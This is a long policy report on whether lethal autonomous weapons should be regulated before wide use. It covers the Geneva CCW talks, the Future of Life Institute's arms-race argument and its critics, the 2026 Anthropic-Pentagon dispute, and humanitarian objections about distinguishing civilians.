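# Pre-emptive regulation of lethal autonomous weapons and the arms-race argument

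## What autonomous weapons are and what the dispute is about

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, many of them to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones, often drones, can search an area and attack anything that matches a description in their software. Since 2009, researchers and campaign groups have asked governments to control these weapons before they spread, largely to prevent an arms race. Governments have discussed the issue in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations arms treaty. In November 2026, they extended the talks by two years and left open whether any rules will be legally binding, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported.

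Most existing autonomous weapons look like ordinary guns, missiles or small aircraft, not the mechanical soldiers that the newspaper term "killer robots" suggests. They differ from other weapons in how their targets are chosen.

### Three weapons compared

The crew of a remotely piloted drone watches its video feed from the ground, chooses a target and fires. The US Department of Defense's policy directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls such an aircraft a remotely operated platform because an operator who is not on board actively controls it. The drone may hold its altitude, follow a route and land by itself, but this does not make it an autonomous weapon, because "autonomous" describes a task rather than a whole machine. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, illustrated the point by comparing a landmine with a toaster. Both use a very simple switch and work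 without a person once someone has set them, but the landmine is far more dangerous. The tasks that matter for weapons are selecting a target and applying force to it.

A close-in weapon system is a gun that a warship carries as its last defence against missiles. An incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so they switch the gun to an automatic mode. In this mode, its radar tracks approaching objects, its computer compares their movement with preset criteria, and the gun fires at whatever meets them. A sailor watches and can stop it, but nobody approves each shot, so the gun in this mode is an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense calls this type "operator-supervised" and exempts most defensive systems of this sort from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

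The third case is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to hit. In some models an operator picks the target over a video link. In others the operator only launches the drone, and its software compares sensor readings with a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British weapons policy group Article 36, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. A profile for a military vehicle might combine its shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction, which are examples from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). When the readings match, the drone dives. The person who launched it knew what sort of thing it would hit, but could not know which one, or exactly when and where. The ICRC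 (2026) has given this point much weight.

The ship's gun and the searching drone both meet the definition, yet the gun has caused little controversy. The difference lies in how and where each is used. According to the ICRC, armed forces today generally use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where no civilians are present, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator supervising them in real time. A drone that searches for trucks along a public road has none of these safeguards unless someone builds them in. The ICRC also sees armed forces moving toward such uses, with more kinds of targets, more offensive roles and drones that operate in swarms.

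A landmine selects its victim by weight or movement, with no supervision and no computer, and the ICRC classes it as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. The definition therefore does not require artificial intelligence, although AI makes drones that search for targets far more practical. Soldiers have been laying mines for generations, so it is wrong to describe autonomous weapons as a future technology.

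### Where the line runs

The US Department of Defense classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if the pilot chose its target, even though the missile steers itself once fired and the pilot may have no further contact with it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

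Diplomats in Geneva have reached a similar definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from their expert group, described a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In September 2026 the group settled on a working version. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how to interpret it, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation, they have chosen a specific group. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the system remains within the definition. He added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can find and attack targets on its own therefore falls within the definition even if its makers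 intended it mainly for piloted flight.

Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the outcome as agreement among 128 states on the basic elements of a definition. That is fair, although Turkey accepted the text only as a description, without prejudice to later understandings. The agreement still goes further than governments had managed in the previous decade.

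Some delegations objected to the word "lethal", arguing that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon itself. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that the chair responded by defining the word as the capacity to cause death. A weapon that could kill someone therefore stays within the definition even when its users aim it at a building or a missile. Many people omit "lethal" and say "autonomous weapons", and the two terms mean the same thing in this report.

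### Software that proposes targets

News reports often confuse autonomous weapons with decision-support systems. A decision-support system is software that sifts data, such as drone footage or intercepted signals, and proposes targets. A person then accepts or rejects each proposal, and an aircraft or gun crew carries out the attack. The software does not make the final selection or apply force, so the ICRC excludes it from its definition of an autonomous weapon.

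bdnews24 (2026), a Bangladeshi news site, shows how the two get mixed. Its story on the Geneva talks mentions alarm over "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran, and the next sentence turns to the lack of specific international rules for lethal autonomous weapons. A reader would naturally take these for the same weapons. In the American sense of the word, a semi-autonomous weapon is precisely one whose targets a person has selected.

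The confusion is understandable, because an officer who approves a long list of proposed targets in a few minutes may exercise little judgment, and the result for the people on the list could be the same as if a weapon had chosen them. This is a serious worry about military AI, but it calls for rules on how people use software. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not address it. A report that an army used AI to find its targets does not show that it used an autonomous weapon.

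### Law, control and rivalry

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These duties rest on people, so a commander who launches a drone that searches for targets must judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful. The commander remains accountable for that judgement even though the drone will find its targets later, perhaps while out of contact. States agree that this law covers autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough.

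In response, campaigners have proposed a standard called meaningful human control, under which a person understands, limits and answers for each use of force. Its exact content is disputed. A strict reading, with an operator approving every target, would outlaw the ship's gun, while under a loose one a commander could meet the standard before launch by fixing the area, the duration and the type of target. Governments word their positions with this dispute in mind. The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open what is appropriate. When Turkey accepted the 2026 text, it put on record that "control and human judgment" does not mean constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

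A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive preparations make another less safe and prompt it to arm in turn. For example, a state might buy searching drones to guard its border, and its neighbour, unsure that they will only be used defensively, might buy some too. If each state keeps buying more in response to the other, the two are in an arms race. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more states and to armed groups. An arms race can speed it up, but proliferation can also happen without one, because a manufacturer can sell to anyone and a militia can copy what it captures.

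Pre-emptive regulation means rules, whether bans or restrictions, that governments adopt before a weapon is in wide use. Most proposals for autonomous weapons now take a two-tier approach, which prohibits some weapons and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, has called for a treaty that takes this approach. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The ship's gun would presumably be regulated rather than banned. Any such treaty would also raise the question of verification, or how the parties check that the others comply.

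### The treaty and its expert group

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five protocols. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists their subjects as fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left unexploded after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, so not all parties have the same obligations. Any party may propose a new protocol, and campaigners hope to use this route. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories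 CCW* lists 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. They then created the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017 and has carried on the discussion since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group resembles a small diplomatic conference more than a technical panel, because it is open to every party to the convention, and states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups can take part in its work. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate the elements of an "instrument" without prejudging what kind. The wording was deliberately vague so that governments that want a treaty and governments that want none could work on the same text. The group adopted its report by consensus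 on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's statement to the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Who asked for rules, and when

The demand for controls began outside government, several years before the first meeting in Geneva. The main groups entered in this order:

- **2009:** the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics in robotics, law, philosophy and related fields.
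- **2012:** Human Rights Watch, with its first report on the subject, *Losing Humanity*.
- **2013:** the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that now goes by Stop Killer Robots.
- **July 2015:** the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, with an open letter from AI and robotics researchers.
- **December 2015:** the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a Dutch-based organisation that promotes accountability in the design and use of robots.

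These groups overlap. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey helped to found both the 2009 committee and the 2015 foundation, and the committee and Human Rights Watch were among the founders of the Campaign. The groups' demands, and their reasons for them, have sometimes differed.

It is too late to regulate all autonomous weapons pre-emptively, because mines and ship-defence guns came into wide use long ago. The proposal can still apply to weapons that armed forces have yet to adopt on a large scale, especially drones that search for people or vehicles where civilians may be present. The dispute is about whether rules for those weapons should come before wide use, and whether a treaty could prevent an arms race in them. The answers may differ, since a government might want early rules to protect civilians and still expect its rivals to arm.

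## The Future of Life Institute's argument for a ban

In July 2015 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, released an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute hosted the letter and managed the signatures, and it has built its own case for a ban on the same reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is only four paragraphs long. Its argument runs:

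1. Armed forces could deploy autonomous weapons within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. The weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them, and they will become cheap and ubiquitous.
4. It is then only a matter of time before they reach the black market, and with it terrorists, dictators and warlords.
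5. Therefore governments should prevent the race by banning "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The signatories had in mind weapons such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria. They excluded cruise missiles, and drones whose pilots make every targeting decision. The word "offensive" presumably also excludes a warship's missile-defence gun, although the letter defines neither that word nor "meaningful human control". The signatories did not object to military AI as such, and thought it could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without creating new tools for killing people.

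The signatories also gave only one sentence to the arguments most people think of first, that robots might spare the soldiers of the side that owns them and might therefore make wars easier to start. They then turned to what they called the key question, whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. Their case does not depend on autonomous weapons being inaccurate, because a drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would still be cheap enough for a warlord to buy.

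They also had a professional motive. They wrote that most AI researchers do not want to build weapons and fear that colleagues who do will provoke a public backlash against the field. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

### Who signed, and what they could vouch for

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people as signatories by January 2016. The total has since reached 34,378. The signatories included over a dozen current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, as well as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and 21 of his staff. The press paid more attention to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Noam Chomsky.

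The researchers were well placed to judge the first premise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had defended it before governments in Geneva that April. He described the case he made there in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An autonomous weapon needs a vehicle, a way to perceive its surroundings, a way to make tactical decisions, and something lethal to carry. By 2015 all of these existed separately: quadcopters could fly through narrow windows, and the software in self-driving cars could track pedestrians. Russell added that a weapon is in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because the car must never fail, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army. An army that wants better odds can send three. (If each fails one time in five, independently of the others, all three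 fail less than one time in a hundred.)

Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates, who sided with Russell, said at the time that the weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, but Russell's robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops".

The other premises concern how states and arms markets behave, subjects on which the signatories had no special expertise and offered no evidence. The whole argument depends on the claim that an arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major power develops these weapons, yet the letter does not explain how one state's programme would set off another's. Taken literally, this premise also makes an effective ban harder to achieve, because every major power would have to join.

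It also does not follow that weapons made from ordinary materials will be cheap. A fighter jet needs no enriched uranium either, but few countries can build one. The claim is plausible for small drones made largely from commercial parts, but much less so for an autonomous submarine.

The letter also omits a premise it needs, that a ban would work. The weapons' low cost weakens the signatories' case here, because inspectors will struggle to find a weapon that anyone can assemble from ordinary parts.

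### Ackerman's case against a ban

Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, emphasized this difficulty within days of the letter's release. In *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, he had already rejected the pre-emptive ban that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012.

His first objection was that a ban would be futile. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* explained that companies want quadcopters that fly longer, carry more and need less supervision so they can make money delivering parcels, and that armies want the same improvements. It argued that nobody is going to halt that research, and that turning the results into weapons faces far fewer barriers than making a nerve agent.

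Ackerman also thought that a ban might lead to more deaths. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him at length on this. Soldiers follow rules of engagement based on questions such as whether a person has a weapon and is pointing it at them. Ackerman believed that sensors could answer such questions, and that robots would one day identify enemy combatants as well as people do, or better. He compared them to self-driving cars, which need only be somewhat safer than human drivers to be worth having. If armed robots could reduce casualties, he asked, are we not obliged to develop them? He said that people could have worried that the first thrown rock would make killing easier, just as they worry about armed robots, and he blamed those who decide to use a weapon.

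Russell, Walsh and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped found the institute, replied in the same magazine. Russell later answered the casualties argument in Issues in Science and Technology, writing that it assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. Civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves if more parties use the weapons, more often and in less clear situations. For example, if a new weapon killed half as many civilians per attack as the old one but its owners attacked ten times as often, five times as many civilians would die.

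I think this is a good answer to the claim that we are obliged to build the weapons, but it depends on a prediction about how they would be used, which Ackerman could dispute.

Gizmodo's writer, who had signed the letter, replied that Ackerman had overlooked the words "beyond meaningful human control". This is less convincing, because many campaigners would say that a robot that applies the rules of engagement and fires by itself is beyond such control. Vice's writer made the better point that software that can tell a civilian from a combatant could advise a human soldier instead of replacing one. But this requires a communication link between the soldier and the weapon, and an enemy can jam it, which is one reason armies want autonomy.

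Russell answered the objection that a ban would be futile by pointing to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which he considers quite effective. The letter was mainly about mass production by armies, which a treaty might restrain without restricting parcel delivery by drone, though Ackerman was surely right that no treaty can stop a determined hobbyist from arming a drone.

### The founders' letter and *Slaughterbots*

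Walsh organised a second letter in August 2017. Conn (2017) reported in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* that founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies in 26 countries had signed it. Musk and Hassabis signed again, and so did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio said he signed because of his own sense of ethics, the danger of escalation and the harm such weapons would do to AI's good uses.

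In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders addressed the new expert group in Geneva, whose first meeting had just been cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues. They added two dangers to the 2015 list: that fighting would become too fast for people to follow, and that someone might hack the weapons. They asked governments to find "means to prevent an arms race", which could include rules much milder than a ban. The letter never uses the word "ban", although Conn's headline announced a call for one.

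That November, Russell showed *Slaughterbots* at the Geneva talks, a short film that the institute funded and he made with a British production company. In the film, an arms company's chief executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and student activists. Russell hoped to replace the image of the Terminator, which in his view had led the public to regard autonomous weapons as science fiction. The Russian ambassador was not persuaded, and told him angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

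The film's basic mechanism is plausible. In 2018 a Swiss government drone centre fired a three-gram charge at a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

Paul Scharre disputed nearly everything else. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon before joining the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in it:

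- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these questionable at best and in some cases fanciful. He wrote that armies were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He added that a treaty would not prevent terrorists from building crude robotic weapons.

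Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues from the institute answered him in January 2018. They still thought it plausible that such drones could become weapons of mass destruction, and said the record of past bans contradicted his view that a new one would fail. They considered it wishful thinking that an unregulated arms race would make people safer.

Much of this dispute is about the number of drones. Chicken wire protects a window but not a crowd in a street, and an attacker can choose to target the crowd. A terrorist group working in a garage might produce dozens of drones, but the millions that the institute fears would have to come from an arms industry. A treaty that kept states from mass-producing them could therefore prevent the film's worst scenario while doing little about milder ones.

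Scharre also doubted that a ban would cover the weapons in the film at all, because they target such specific people. I find this his most awkward point for the institute. If an attacker loads one senator's photograph into a drone, a person has selected the target, so the weapon is only semi-autonomous under the American definition. A drone ordered to kill every man of fighting age would be autonomous. A treaty that used this definition would therefore cover drones used for such massacres but not those used for assassinations.

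The security researcher Nicholas Weaver shared the institute's fear but urged governments to fund research into anti-drone systems now, so that they can produce them quickly when needed. He noted that these systems could not be secret military equipment if police were to carry them in their cars. A government could follow his advice and also support a treaty.

### Weapons of mass destruction, and a test for general AI

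In June 2020 the institute published a fuller statement of its position, *FLI’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, by Taylor Jones. It kept the arms-race argument and added two others.

The institute's first argument is that swarms of small, cheap drones would be a new class of weapon of mass destruction. Killing very large numbers of people with rifles takes very many soldiers, who must be recruited, paid and persuaded, and doing it with piloted drones takes very many pilots. Autonomy removes this limit because one person can launch any number of weapons that need no supervision. Jones concluded that a small group could inflict harm far out of proportion to its size, and could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity if it had the data.

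Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that a lethal quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. He acknowledged that this involved speculation. He added that a swarm's owner, unlike the owner of nuclear weapons, could go from killing ten people to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold at which other states would react.

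This argument is more precise than the one in the 2015 letter, but it supports a narrower ban. It applies to small weapons that target people and can be packed by the million into a container, and it gives no reason to prohibit autonomous tanks. Some of the institute's allies recognized this. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston, where they discussed a rule that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. The rule would have outlawed the swarms but let the great powers keep their robot submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to push constantly against the size limit, and he disliked conceding that machines may decide whom to kill.

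Jones instead defined autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control, and exempted missile defences because their targets are not human. This makes the ban easier to defend, but the definition relies on a disputed standard.

Her other addition concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Jones argued that if states cannot avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is hard to see how they could avoid a reckless race to AGI, in which the winner might take everything. A weapons treaty would give them practice in making and keeping commitments about AI. It would also set a precedent, because she thought that governments that have accepted that software may decide to kill will find it difficult to insist on human responsibility for decisions in courts and hospitals.

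The comparison works only if autonomous weapons are easier to control than AGI, and they may not be. Thousands of workshops can make a small drone, while only a handful of companies can train the most advanced AI models, and they need enormous data centres to do it. Governments might fail to control drones and still manage to monitor the data centres. They might also agree on drones, where the leading powers have little at stake, and then race for AGI anyway. The precedent has some value, but I would not infer much about AGI from the outcome in Geneva, good or bad.

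### What the institute would accept instead

Jones did not expect a treaty soon. The talks in Geneva had produced little beyond guiding principles, and the countries with the most advanced programmes had the most to lose from a ban. She wrote that the institute still wanted a binding treaty, ideally with enforcement, but that even one without it could do good, as the convention on biological weapons had. Failing that, she listed several partial measures:

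- national rules, or agreements outside the Geneva talks, on how much human control a weapon requires;
- an international understanding of the limits that the existing law of war places on autonomy, on the model of the Montreux process, which restated the law for private military companies without creating new duties;
- reviews of the legality of new weapons;
- political declarations, which states can make without binding themselves.

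She regarded these as ways to keep people in control while support for a treaty grew. She also called for efforts to stigmatise the weapons and to bring soldiers, companies and AI researchers into the discussion. All of this had to happen early, because once armies have planned their strategies around autonomous weapons, or factories are mass-producing them, it is probably too late to prevent the worst.

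This list is in some tension with the 2015 letter. If one power pushing ahead makes a race virtually inevitable, a declaration that the power can ignore is unlikely to stop it. The partial measures make more sense on the weaker assumption that races can be slowed, or made less dangerous, even when some states keep building the weapons.

### Promises by companies

The institute also appealed directly to the people who might build the weapons. In July 2018 it launched a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories promised not to take part in or support their development, manufacture, trade or use, and called on governments to pass laws against them. According to the institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), more than 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed by the end of the month. Google DeepMind and its founders were among them, as were Musk and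 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research.

The pledge was voluntary, and companies' attitudes to military work have changed a good deal since. In February 2025 Google dropped its public 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had signed both letters and the pledge, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition and a need for democracies to lead in AI. Dropping the promise did not in itself break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

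That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). None of this shows that a signatory has built an autonomous weapon. As of the paper's April 2026 update, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of the most advanced AI models in such a weapon.

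### Anthropic and the Department of War

The clearest test of a company's refusal came in 2026 and involved Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and was founded in 2021, after the pledge began. Its terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

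The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, most of which is undisputed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would either label it a risk to the military supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

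Anthropic was asking for a delay on autonomous weapons rather than a ban. Amodei's main objection was that Claude was not reliable enough to run them, and the Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark wanted them prohibited even if engineers could make them effective, because they would spread and fuel escalation.

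The Pentagon denied that the quarrel was about autonomous weapons or surveillance. Its officials argued that a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war, according to WXXI News' *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). The lawyer Joel Thayer made a more careful version of the argument in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He said a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not become part of military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations, because those decisions belong to people who answer to voters.

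Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes against it. In August 2026 the California court ruled largely in its favour. It found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and noted that they had continued to seek a contract with the company while treating it as a potential saboteur. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory alter it through updates. The majority also attributed the designation to the failed negotiations rather than to Anthropic's public statements.

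On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

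Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to restrain autonomous weapons. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal, and one of OpenAI's robotics managers resigned in protest, according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026). The Pentagon also cleared xAI for classified systems. Anthropic could not have enforced its limits, since they existed only in the contract and the company cannot directly see how the military uses Claude. Some autonomous weapons, such as drones that hunt for trucks, also do not need a large language model.

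Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, objects that Anthropic set its limit in the wrong place. She accuses the US military of using Claude to propose targets in Iran that officers then approve within seconds. Anthropic's limit, like a ban on autonomous weapons, does not cover such decision-support software.

### Back to governments

Tegmark praised Anthropic's stand on the day of the deadline but said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He asked lawmakers to put the limits into law, in the United States and globally. He and Thayer both think that a company is the wrong body to decide, but Thayer would leave the decision with the officials who run the war, while Tegmark wants a statute that binds those officials.

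The United States has no such statute. Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to give notice when it changes its policy directive on them. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the military's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. Some members had introduced bills.

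Internationally, the institute returned to its original demand. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders. At the forum, ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty at the Geneva conference in November. When the conference extended the talks instead, Tegmark complained to the Los Angeles Times (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026) that states had settled for a fourteenth year of discussion.

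## The case made by robotics scholars and humanitarian groups

The Future of Life Institute's case is mainly about how states will react to each other. Robotics scholars and humanitarian groups share that worry, but most of their arguments concern the people the weapons would fire at. Those arguments would apply even if only one army had autonomous weapons.

### The Foundation for Responsible Robotics

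Noel Sharkey and Aimee van Wynsberghe launched the foundation in London on 11 December 2015 with more than 20 other scholars. Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had been warning about autonomous weapons in the press since 2007. Van Wynsberghe taught the ethics of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. According to IBTimes UK, they worried about what Sharkey called "the big dumb robots", which companies and governments were putting to work without thinking through the effects. Their examples included robots that film old people in their homes, robot childminders, and police drones armed with tasers. They had little interest in the prospect of AI taking over the world.

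The foundation's main principle is that people must answer for what robots do. In Parkin (2015), *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy*, van Wynsberghe said that "robots are only as responsible as the humans who build and use them". Sharkey wanted policy to set out a clear chain of responsibility leading back to a manufacturer or a government.

*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Parliament, surveyed organisations that work on AI ethics. It attributes to the foundation the view that autonomous weapons call for pre-emptive regulation because they could seriously harm society, but it cites no document for this. Elsewhere, the study reports that the foundation wants laws on AI in general to be in place before anyone deploys the technology, so Bird and colleagues may simply have applied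 that general position to weapons.

The same passage covers the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions with more than 20 million members. The IEEE recommended audit trails, predictable behaviour, and operators whom investigators can identify and hold responsible. It considered weapons designed to act outside human control unethical. UNI Global Union's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, "including cyber warfare", in a single sentence under the heading "Ban AI Arms Race". The union gives no argument for the ban, and nearly everything else in the document is about the workplace. Such entries show that many kinds of organisation wanted controls, but they add little to the case for them.

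The foundation has published little about weapons in its own name. Parkin's launch announcement mentions killing in armed conflict once, in a list of jobs that robots might do. The Science Media Centre's summary of the press briefing, *media launch of Foundation for Responsible Robotics*, mentions human rights violations and mass unemployment but not weapons. The foundation's first report, in 2017, was about sex robots. Its second was about drones, but it covered disaster relief, wildlife protection and journalism, according to Barton's *New report highlights how drones can be used for good of society* (2018). Sharkey said at the time that he had long campaigned against the excessive use of drones in war, and that "we mustn't throw the baby out with the bathwater".

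Sharkey did that campaigning mostly through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Sauer (2016), in *ICRAC and the responsible robotics revolution*, explains that the committee works on regulating robotic weapons, while Sharkey helped start the foundation to promote peaceful robotics. Not all of his statements about weapons can therefore be credited to the foundation. Sharkey chaired the committee for years and is now its emeritus chair. According to ICRAC, his successor is Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York.

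### Telling civilians from combatants

The committee's oldest objection is that the machines will kill the wrong people. Sharkey explained why in June 2023 to the UK House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, whose *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records his argument. Machine learning is a form of statistical pattern recognition. Developers train a system on many examples and then test it on new ones of the same general kind. This works for chess, because a new game is still chess. But on a battlefield, the number of unanticipated situations may be infinite, and the enemy is trying to create more of them.

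Sharkey gave the example of a group of US marines in Afghanistan who had caught some insurgents in an alleyway. The marines had already raised their guns when they noticed the men were carrying a coffin. They lowered the guns, took off their helmets and let the men pass. Sharkey thought an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all. If its programmers then taught it to spare people with coffins, he added, all insurgents would start carrying coffins.

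The first half of this story is weaker evidence than it looks. If the men were insurgents, the law probably allowed the marines to shoot, so the marines showed mercy rather than skill at telling civilians from fighters. The second half is better evidence, because fighters can use any fixed rule that a machine follows to recognise civilians to work out how to pass as civilians.

Richard Moyes of Article 36, who was then coordinating Stop Killer Robots, gave the same committee a legal version of the objection. Whether a soldier may attack someone depends on the context. No physical feature is enough to decide this, and even carrying a gun does not automatically make a person a lawful target. This is a problem for Ackerman's proposal that sensors could apply the rules of engagement by checking whether a person has a weapon and where it is pointed. Moyes also feared that software would learn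 to treat people of a certain age, sex or skin colour as combatants. He said that the US drone programme had already counted men between 16 and 70 who died near a strike as military casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) gives algorithmic bias as one reason to prohibit weapons that target people.

The seriousness of the problem depends heavily on the target. Sharkey described a German gun called MANTIS that shoots down mortar shells in flight, which he considers a legitimate defence. A shell in flight is always a military object. But according to the manufacturer's small print, he said, the system can also work out where a shell came from. An army could use this to fire back automatically, without anyone checking whether the mortar was in a village full of civilians.

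This objection depends partly on the state of the technology, and image recognition has improved since 2023. Better software could weaken the objection considerably when the targets are tanks and artillery. Such software would help less when the targets are people, because a fighter and a farmer can look the same to any sensor and an enemy will adapt to whatever features the software relies on.

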